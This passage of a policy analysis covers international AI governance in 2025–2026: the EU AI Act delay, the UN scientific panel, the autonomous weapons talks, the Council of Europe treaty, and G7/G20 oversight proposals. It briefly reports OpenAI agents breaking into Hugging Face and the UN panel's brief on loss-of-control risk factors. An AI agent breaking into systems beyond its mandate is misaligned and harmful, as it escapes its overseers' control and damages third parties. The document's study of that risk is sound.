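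But Europeans had strong reasons of their own to want a delay. The organisations writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were far behind schedule, so companies did not know exactly what they would have to do. Several governments had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. A 2025 Commission text, published by the Council of the EU, lists guidelines still in preparation, including those on which systems count as high-risk. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister also called for a pause, as did Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report had blamed regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness.

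The EU's choice of which rules to postpone also suggests that the delay had European causes. It postponed the high-risk rules, which apply to thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers as well as American suppliers. It kept the enforcement date for the rules on the most capable models, which apply mainly to American developers. The Commission's proposal would also have given the AI Office more control over products that a developer builds on its own model. An amendment written mainly to satisfy Washington would more likely have eased the rules for American developers.

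The delay therefore probably came mostly from within Europe. American pressure may have affected its timing or made it harder to oppose, but the joint trade statement of August 2025 does not mention the AI Act, and no published document describes the delay as part of a bargain. Nobody can quantify each side's share. American technology companies also lobbied in Brussels, often for the same changes as European ones, so some of the pressure cannot be attributed to one side alone.

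The episode also shows that the law is durable. An American president cannot repeal it, and it stays in force from one Commission to the next unless the European Parliament and the member states agree to change it. But when both wanted a change, they made it in about eight months.

### Enforcement and the risk of retaliation

Regulation through market access seems to suit a period of distrust. It depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe, so the Commission doesn't need an American signature, a Senate vote, a friendly president or faith in Washington's promises. The record so far partly supports this view, since most American developers stayed in the code and reported incidents to Brussels despite the Greenland dispute.

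However, a company's home government can punish Europe for enforcing the law. In July the Trump administration opened a trade investigation the day after the Commission fined Google under its separate rules for online platforms. The Commission imposed that fine despite months of threats, so the prospect of retaliation does not always prevent enforcement, though it may make officials more cautious. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times investigation, von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September whether to regulate AI more heavily, partly because doing so could harm Europe's geopolitical position if other countries did not follow.

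Washington would find it harder to justify retaliating against EU action over the break-ins than against a fine for market power. California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times, so the Commission is not alone in thinking that OpenAI may have broken the law. California also gives the Commission an ally inside the United States, and domestic allies of this kind helped foreign governments at the Bonn summit. The administration might also defend Anthropic less readily than Google because of its quarrel with Anthropic.

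Export controls could cause a more direct conflict than tariffs. Suppose the AI Office demands access to a model to test it, and the US Commerce Department forbids the developer to give foreign nationals access, as it did in June. The developer would face a European fine if it refused the AI Office and American civil or criminal penalties if it agreed. It would almost certainly obey Washington. It could also withdraw the model from Europe, which would end its dispute with the Commission but leave European users without the product.

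How much the law depends on American restraint therefore varies with what the Commission tries to do. Companies can easily answer questions and report incidents, and Washington has so far tolerated this. A large fine would be more likely to bring tariffs, which the EU might accept if the breach were serious enough. The United States could most easily block the testing of an unreleased model, because the weights, the engineers and usually the computers are on its territory.

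## The UN's AI panel, the autonomous weapons talks and the Council of Europe's AI treaty

The EU could pass the AI Act because its members had agreed long before that a majority could outvote the rest on laws of this kind. Most bodies with wider membership have no such agreement, so what they can do depends heavily on their decision rules. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly outvoted the United States by 117 to 2 and appointed a scientific panel on AI. Nine months later, Russia kept the word "negotiate" out of the final text of a conference on autonomous weapons, where every decision needs consensus. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has written an AI treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, and none did in its first year.

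### How the UN appointed its panel over an American objection

In September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments. Negotiators in New York then spent several months on the details, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, on 26 August 2025.

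Under the resolution, the panel's 40 experts are to write one report a year summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe the likely effects of a rule but cannot tell governments to adopt it. They may also publish shorter briefs on specific subjects. Unlike the EU's AI Office, they cannot demand documents from companies.

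Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had reviewed the applications. As Guterres emphasised, the members serve in a personal capacity, so an American scientist can take part without the US government's approval.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution creating the AI panel without a vote. The United States could have requested one but did not. At the same meeting, it requested a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and lost 114 to 1, according to the UN's summary.

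The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the experts. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. She asked for a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

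Many American allies publicly took the other side. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and more than a dozen other countries, including Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel. They risked little, because the vote committed no government to change anything. Majority voting works in the Assembly largely because states tolerate being outvoted on texts that do not bind them. The American delegate also warned the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technology. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so the warning more likely reflects a fear of where the Dialogue might lead.

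### What the panel and the Dialogue have produced

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety, and describes the dilemma at the centre of the panel's findings. Governments need evidence to govern AI well, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may miss their chance to prevent harm. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). On that estimate, task complexity would grow between three and eight times in the year between two annual reports.

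The panel can respond faster by publishing briefs. On 21 September it released its first, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises three conditions that researchers had long warned could lead to losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said all three had occurred together in a real system rather than a laboratory. The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not take that uncertainty as evidence of safety.

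In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's July report defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train it. He traces the wording through earlier definitions by the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Since governments often copy such definitions into law, the omission could make it harder to hold developers accountable. The panel's September brief partly addresses this criticism by naming OpenAI and criticising current training methods. But when the panel announced the brief, it said that basic security practices "were overlooked", without saying by whom.

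The brief is the best example so far of what the panel can do without American support. It gave every government an assessment of an American company's accident from a source other than the company or Washington. Most governments have no AI safety institute and could not have produced such an assessment themselves. However, the experts work from existing research, and here they had plenty because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in and METR had investigated it. If a company kept a similar accident secret, the panel would have little to assess. The United States, the UN's largest funder, could also make the panel's work harder by withholding money.

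The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. 每经网's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026) reports about 1,500 attendees and four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, gaps in countries' capacities, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), participants called for moving from abstract ethics to practical measures. These calls are not binding, and the meeting was not yet cooperation by Keohane's test.

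The Dialogue gave a hearing to states that the smaller groups leave out. 王 and 陈 (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, report a presentation by Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. He said that developing countries generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their security and help write standards, and he praised China for building such capacity through the UN. China, which has proposed an AI organisation of its own, had asked the panel in February to make capacity-building a core issue. An American boycott of the Dialogue would give Chinese officials more influence over its agenda. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

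### How one state can block the weapons talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. They add protocols to it, each restricting a type of weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. They have adopted five, the last in 2003, on unexploded munitions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

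Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss them, and experts met informally in each of the next three years. In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

The parties and the expert group both decide by consensus, not by vote. The chair presents a text, and a single objection blocks it, even if 127 states support it. The same rule applies to procedure. On 16 November 2026, the first day of the convention's five-yearly review conference, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

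Decision-making by consensus is much of the reason the parties took 13 years to agree to start developing rules. Opponents of a treaty could accept each new round of talks because no round committed them to a treaty. Under their 2023 mandate, the experts were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). The mandate left the nature of that instrument open. The experts spent three years on this task. Their chair told a UN preparatory meeting that they adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

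States also disagreed about whether new binding rules were needed. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia considers the existing laws of war sufficient, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol.

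On 29 October a committee of all the General Assembly's members voted 163 to 5 to urge the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. The vote could not bind the parties, and it overstates support for a treaty because the resolution mentioned only "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a ban, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

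### The last night in Geneva

Before the conference, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028. Most states taking part backed the proposal early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then changed. Løvold writes in favour of a treaty, but he records the wording in enough detail to show what each concession removed.

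| Time | What the parties would have agreed to |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol and complete a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
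| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

The alternative that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", repeated the verbs of the 2023 mandate, so accepting it would have meant almost no progress. The final text went slightly further, giving the experts two years to write a whole instrument instead of a set of elements. The parties will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol. That decision will also need consensus, so the United States and Russia can each still block a binding protocol.

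Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiations. Putnam described this tactic of citing limits at home to get better terms abroad. The tactic is stronger when 128 states must reach consensus, because the government willing to accept the least sets the limit for all the others. Nobody could check whether Moscow had really restricted the delegation. The majority could either accept what Russia would allow or leave without a new mandate.

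The Biden and Trump administrations both resisted a binding treaty because of American military interests. The Biden administration nevertheless voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, while the Trump administration voted against the one in 2026. The Trump administration's hostility to UN processes also reduced the diplomatic support that Washington had given the talks.

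Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a significant step forward and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross took the opposite view and renewed its call for binding rules (ICRC, 2026). The consensus rule was supposed to keep the states that build autonomous weapons inside an agreement. There is a reasonable case for it, since a treaty matters most if it covers those states, but after 13 years there is still no agreement.

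The other states could adopt a protocol without a major power that stayed away from these talks, but Russia and the United States attend and can block one. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to take it elsewhere, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty in March at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

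Such a treaty binds only the states that join it, but it can influence others if it makes a weapon disreputable. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which governments also negotiated outside the convention, has more than 160 parties, though not the United States, Russia or China. The ban depended on its members feeling safe without mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that they no longer did, and withdrew. A treaty on autonomous weapons that left out Russia would put European members under the same pressure to withdraw.

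### What the Council of Europe's treaty requires

A country that refuses to ratify the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law cannot block others from going ahead with it. Negotiators from the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, finished the text in 2024. A state that signs the treaty indicates that it intends to join, but it takes on the treaty's duties only when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has approved.

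Parties to the treaty must make sure AI use respects human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. They must assess and reduce the risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Someone whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to get enough information to challenge the decision, and must have a way to complain. If a welfare office used AI to stop a family's benefits, for instance, the family would need access to an explanation and a remedy. Each party needs an effective oversight body and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, but the treaty provides for no court or fines.

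The Council of Europe's treaty excludes defence altogether, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Research and development before a system's release are also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The treaty therefore does not cover the autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva, and it does little to limit an intelligence agency's use of AI.

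The treaty covers private companies less firmly than public bodies. Each party chooses whether to apply the treaty's duties to companies directly or to deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures". The United States and some other governments had wanted to limit the treaty to the public sector, while the European Commission wanted companies included. The compromise helped make it possible for the United States to sign, and it remained in the text when American policy changed.

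President Biden's administration signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened, along with the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Israel and others. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. Donald Trump returned to office four months after the American signature, and the United States did not ratify the treaty. A government that has only signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose, and even that duty ends once the government makes clear that it will not join. Trump formally renounced the American signature on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019, but his administration could avoid the AI treaty's main duties by taking no action, which was also enough in the case of the Trade and Technology Council.

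The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. This is a low threshold, but in the first year EU countries left signing to the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member. Unless some EU countries join separately, the three must be non-EU members such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention shows that a treaty can start slowly and still attract many members. It set the same threshold for taking effect, opened for signature in 2001, and took effect in 2004. The US Senate approved it in 2006, and about 80 countries have now joined. But its members get help from foreign police in preserving and collecting electronic evidence, which they cannot easily get on their own. Under the AI treaty, governments mostly agree to restrain themselves and companies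 at home. They can do that by passing their own laws, so they have less reason to join quickly.

Without the United States, the treaty can still set terms for the countries that join. It would change least in the EU, where the AI Act already contains most of what the treaty requires and joining would be closer to what Keohane calls harmony. It could matter more in countries such as Moldova or Ukraine, which have less AI law of their own. It would have little direct effect on frontier models, because the companies that make the best ones are in countries that have not ratified it.

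### Whether texts without enforcement have any effect

Critics say governments keep producing documents instead of limits. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI, called the Geneva decision "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussion for years. Nicole van Rooijen, who leads Stop Killer Robots, pointed out that armies are already using autonomous technology on the battlefield. On this view, such talks can do harm as well as waste time, because a government can cite them as evidence that it takes the problem seriously while it keeps buying the weapons. The criticism fits the weapons talks well but is weaker against the UN panel, which was not set up to impose limits.

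An international text can gain force later, when a more powerful body adopts its principles. In 1981 the Council of Europe opened a convention on personal data that, like its AI treaty, needed five ratifications to come into force. That took four years, and the United States never joined. But the EU based its 1995 data protection law on the convention's principles. That law introduced the adequacy rule, which was the basis for the two court rulings that led the United States to offer new limits on its intelligence agencies' surveillance of Europeans.

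That process took more than thirty years, and it needed the EU's large market and a court willing to annul agreements to put pressure behind the principles. The AI Office or national regulators could make similar use of the AI treaty and the panel's reports, because they need definitions and evidence that they did not produce themselves. A rule on autonomous weapons is harder to enforce this way, because the AI Act excludes military systems and no regulator can use market access to put pressure on the Russian army.

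## Proposals for a new AI body at the G7 and G20

Between September and November 2026, Canada, Britain and the EU each called for new international oversight of advanced AI, but none had won American support by early December. They are working through the G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the EU, and the G20, which adds China, India, Russia and other large economies. Neither group has a treaty or permanent staff. Members decide by consensus, as in the Geneva weapons talks, so the United States can keep a new body out of any joint text, though it cannot stop other governments from founding one elsewhere.

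### The AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Governments had already held four summits devoted to AI.

| Summit | Main message | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion belong together; institutes should cooperate | Ten countries and the EU |
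| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable | About 60 signatories, including China and India |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More countries should share in AI's benefits, through voluntary cooperation | More than 85 countries, including the United States and China |

The most useful results came from side agreements. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish how they would handle dangerous capabilities.

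The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Stan (2026) recalls in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris against paralysing AI with regulation. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

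### The Hiroshima process and the Evian statement

The G7 began its own work on AI in 2023, under Japan's presidency. The Hiroshima process, named after that year's summit, produced eleven principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Under the code, companies should test their models for serious risks, share information about incidents and protect the models from theft.

In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire on seven subjects, including how they identify risks and who is responsible for them, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms. Meta and the leading Chinese developers did not take part.

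Nobody audits the answers, and a company that ignores the scheme faces no penalty. Companies answer in their own words, which makes comparison hard. One can complete the form by writing that it tests every model "extensively", while another lists its tests and their results. The scheme still saves companies from explaining their practices separately to seven governments, and it puts their claims on record. In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices.

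At Evian in June 2026, G7 leaders went a little further, agreeing to share data and "impartial evaluations" of AI models and to develop common standards for assessing them, according to Bitter. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that they also ordered a study of frontier models covering financial stability, productivity and jobs. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session alongside executives from AI companies in every other G7 country and one from India.

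The United States endorsed shared evaluation in June, but the leaders did not create a body to carry out the evaluations. Three months later the White House obstructed Britain, the country best equipped to do them, by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from its institute, which needs access to the models to evaluate them.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In mid-September Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the world could use a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September, after speaking to other G20 countries. Solomon said the new body would evaluate AI models before their release (The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026)). The same day, Canada and 19 other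 countries called at the UN for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push for regulation (The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)).

Carney suggested a more modest approach in November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, with governments starting by finding ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents. The day before, he and Xi Jinping had agreed to strengthen cooperation on AI governance, but EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) points out that the Canadian account of their meeting named no organisation or timetable.

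Solomon's board and Carney's starting points would require very different institutions. A board that tests models before release would need laboratories, specialists and the developers' cooperation, while one that shares lessons would need little more than a small office and governments willing to send it reports. Canada could begin with sharing lessons and add testing later, though neither man has publicly set out such a plan.

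The press reports name no members either. Solomon took the idea to the G7, which excludes China, while Carney discussed AI governance with Xi. Whether China is a member affects what the board could do. American companies would be very unlikely to hand unreleased models to a body with Chinese officials on its staff, and Washington would probably forbid it. A board that only collected accident reports could include China with much less risk.

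It is also unclear how the board would learn of incidents. The easiest source would be authorities that already receive reports. Signatories of the EU's code must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical ones to a state agency. These authorities could pass on summaries if their confidentiality rules allowed it. The board would then depend on companies to notice incidents and report them honestly, so it would need a way to check.

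Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories support the board and demand such checks. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, want the EU to be able to verify what companies say about their computing power and test results. On 3 December, Solomon said that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

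### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to use it to negotiate a global agreement on AI, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the plan and added some detail.

The Manchester Compact would ask governments to agree on four "guardrails": people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, developers must disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts must check that models are safe, and there must be safeguards against misuse. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) emphasizes that the compact is a proposal that no other government has yet accepted. The AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December.

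Burnham worries most that AI will increasingly develop better AI with little human involvement. The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These limitations are a reason for the compact but also a difficulty for it, because independent checks can only be as good as the methods available.

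The compact proposes principles rather than a new organisation, so the United States could accept it more easily than it could accept Canada's board. The EU would have to change little, because the AI Act already requires incident reporting and risk assessment. Agreeing to independent checks would require more of the United States, which has kept its own tests voluntary, and of Britain itself.

Britain will seek the international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from members of Parliament who want stronger oversight at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). This lets the government avoid writing rules that it might soon have to rewrite. But it is asking others to accept independent checks that its own institute has no legal power to impose. In Kydd's terms, a British law would be a costly signal, because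 companies might respond by delaying products in Britain. The £500 million in the recent budget for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils is a weaker signal.

Burnham's closeness to Washington could help or hurt his push for global rules. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same UN speech in which he promoted those rules. The partnership may get him a hearing in the White House, but Chinese officials have reason to doubt that a military partner of the United States is a neutral broker. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) says Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

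### The EU's push after the midterms

In November, European Commission officials renewed their failed effort to win Trump over to a global AI pact, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. They hoped that his party's midterm losses and voters' anger at technology companies would make agreement more likely. Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to raise the subject with Congress, but expected progress to be slow. Henna Virkkunen is pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk mentions no draft text or particular institution.

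The Europeans' best hope in Congress is domestic legislation, because Congress cannot negotiate a pact itself. It could pass a law requiring American developers to report incidents or submit to tests, if Trump signed it or enough Republicans voted to override his veto. Such a law would give a future administration something to offer in negotiations for a pact, and would matter even without one.

### The American objection and the Miami summit

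On 1 September, before a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said that the United States would urge members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Stan calls the argument procedural, because Washington was trying to stop members from creating bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing different rules. Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, hosted the meeting and invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk.

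Kratsios had said in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The administration argues that regulation slows innovation, that countries should govern technology for themselves, and that existing regulators can handle most uses. The last argument has some merit, since a medical regulator knows more about AI in hospitals than a new world body would. It is weaker for an accident such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because no industry regulator was responsible for the agents.

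The administration objects to sharing control of AI, not to control as such. It had cut off Anthropic's models by letter three months earlier.

The United States got most of what it wanted in North Carolina. In their joint statement (G20, 2026), ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies and to limit new regulation to problems that existing rules cannot address. They also affirmed that consumers would decide which AI models best met their needs. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that Lutnick said all 20 countries had agreed, so Canada, Britain and the EU had accepted this language just before they began promoting their own plans.

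The text does not rule those plans out. Ministers allowed for "engagement in international discussions", acknowledged the G20's earlier AI principles and encouraged work on the science of measuring AI. A group of members could set up a board without breaking any promise in the text. But a government that wants to stay out can now quote a statement that every member approved.

In early December, the G20 leaders had not yet met for their Miami summit, which is set for 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026)). Their envoys were discussing a draft declaration by the start of October (Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026)). Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cites sources who said the United States had hollowed out the agenda. The British presidency matters because the host has much influence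 over what the G20 discusses. South Korea, a member of the network of safety institutes, is due to host in 2028.

### How the Financial Stability Board works

Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, along with international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its charter creates no legal obligations for members. The FSB has a small secretariat in Basel and cannot fine a bank or overrule a government.

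The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has no legal powers of its own and works through officials who have them at home. They agree on a standard by consensus, and each member writes it into its own rules. Teams from other countries review whether the member has done so, and the FSB publishes their findings. Members also agree to let the IMF and the World Bank assess their financial systems.

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) agreed on a standard for banks considered too big to fail. By 2022 they were to fund themselves with shares and long-term debt worth at least 18 percent of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. At a bank with €500 billion of such assets, investors would therefore have to absorb up to €90 billion of losses before taxpayers paid anything. The US Federal Reserve adopted its own version in 2016 and the EU passed one in 2019, without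 anyone having to ratify a treaty.

Governments comply partly to avoid published criticism, which investors read, and partly so that their banks can operate abroad. The Federal Reserve, for instance, can refuse to let a foreign bank open a branch if its home country does not supervise it properly. Market access thus adds pressure that the FSB itself cannot apply, much as it encourages compliance with the EU's AI Act.

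Peer pressure has limits even in finance. In 2014 reviewers for the Basel Committee, which writes the main standards on bank capital, judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept some of the disputed exemptions for years. It has since twice postponed new capital rules for banks' trading because the United States had not yet applied them. When the largest member delays, others fear their own banks will lose business.

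Governments accepted this arrangement because the 2008 crisis had just cost them enormous sums. The collapse of the American bank Lehman Brothers had spread losses around the world, so each government had an interest in how others supervised their banks. The United States and Britain, home to the two largest financial centres, supported common standards. The G20 could also build on an existing body. In April 2009 its leaders enlarged the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had founded in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis, and gave it a stronger mandate.

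The FSB itself now works on AI. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, warned G20 finance ministers in August about the risks of frontier models (Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). Stan reports that Bailey called AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate threat to financial stability. The FSB had also begun a consultation in June on sound practices for adopting AI. This work can make banks' use of AI safer, but it gives nobody authority over the companies that build the models.

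### Where the comparison with finance fails

National supervisors, not the FSB, examine individual banks, and they can demand a bank's records and close it if necessary. Solomon's board would test models itself, so it would do a supervisor's job as well as coordinating. It could instead leave testing to national institutes, but most of them cannot compel a company to cooperate.

Financial regulators also have a common measure. They argue about how to weigh a bank's risks, but they can express the result as a capital ratio. AI testers have no equivalent yet, and the safety institutes gave the same model different scores. A board therefore could not fairly judge whether its members were enforcing the same limit on dangerous capabilities.

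Perhaps the most important difference is which countries the companies come from. The 29 banks on the FSB's 2025 list of globally important banks came from ten countries, so many governments accepted limits on their own banks in return for limits on others'. The best AI models come almost entirely from the United States and China. Canada and Britain would mostly be asking for limits on American companies, and they have few AI companies of their own to limit in exchange.

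Timing is also a problem. The 2015 standard came seven years after Lehman Brothers collapsed and took seven more to apply in full. If AI progresses at the pace the UN's scientific panel estimates, an AI standard that took as long would probably be obsolete before it applied. And no AI accident has yet cost governments nearly as much as the 2008 financial crisis did.

### What middle-sized states could do without Washington

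Carney argued at Davos in January that middle powers should build coalitions issue by issue. British officials had begun doing this before Burnham's proposal. In April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this should not weaken ties with the United States, whose five largest cloud companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power.

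Such a coalition could take on some of a board's tasks much more easily than others.

| Task | What it requires | Prospects without Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Reporting duties in members' own laws | Good; the EU already has such duties |
| Agreeing on test methods | Technical staff | Good; nine members of the institute network already do this without American testers |
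| Testing models on sale | Ordinary access and computing power | Good |
| Reviewing one another's oversight | Regulators with legal powers | Limited until more members pass laws |
| Testing models before release | The developers' consent and no American veto | Poor |

The coalition's best leverage would be its customers. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Canada have about 735 million people between them, many of them wealthy. If all five made independent testing a condition of sale, few American developers could afford to lose those sales. The EU currently has by far the strongest powers to do this, although South Korea also has an AI law. A joint condition would therefore require new legislation in several countries, and the Trump administration would probably threaten them with tariffs.

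Waiting is also risky, because middle powers that have built no frameworks of their own tend to join those Washington convenes, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* observes of Pax Silica. A modest board would give them an alternative. It could grow as the Financial Stability Forum did, which was small and little known for ten years until the G20 enlarged it during a crisis.

If Canada and Britain founded a board in 2027, it would have to last until at least January 2029 for a new American president to join. By then France will have had a new president for over a year and a half, and Britain will be within months of an election that could replace the government that sponsored the board.

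## Talks on AI between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious AI accidents. According to UN figures cited by Tanner and colleagues, the two countries together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. A rule that both accepted would therefore cover most development of frontier models, but the September agreement is much narrower. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what should happen after an alert.

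### The record since 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI. Their officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

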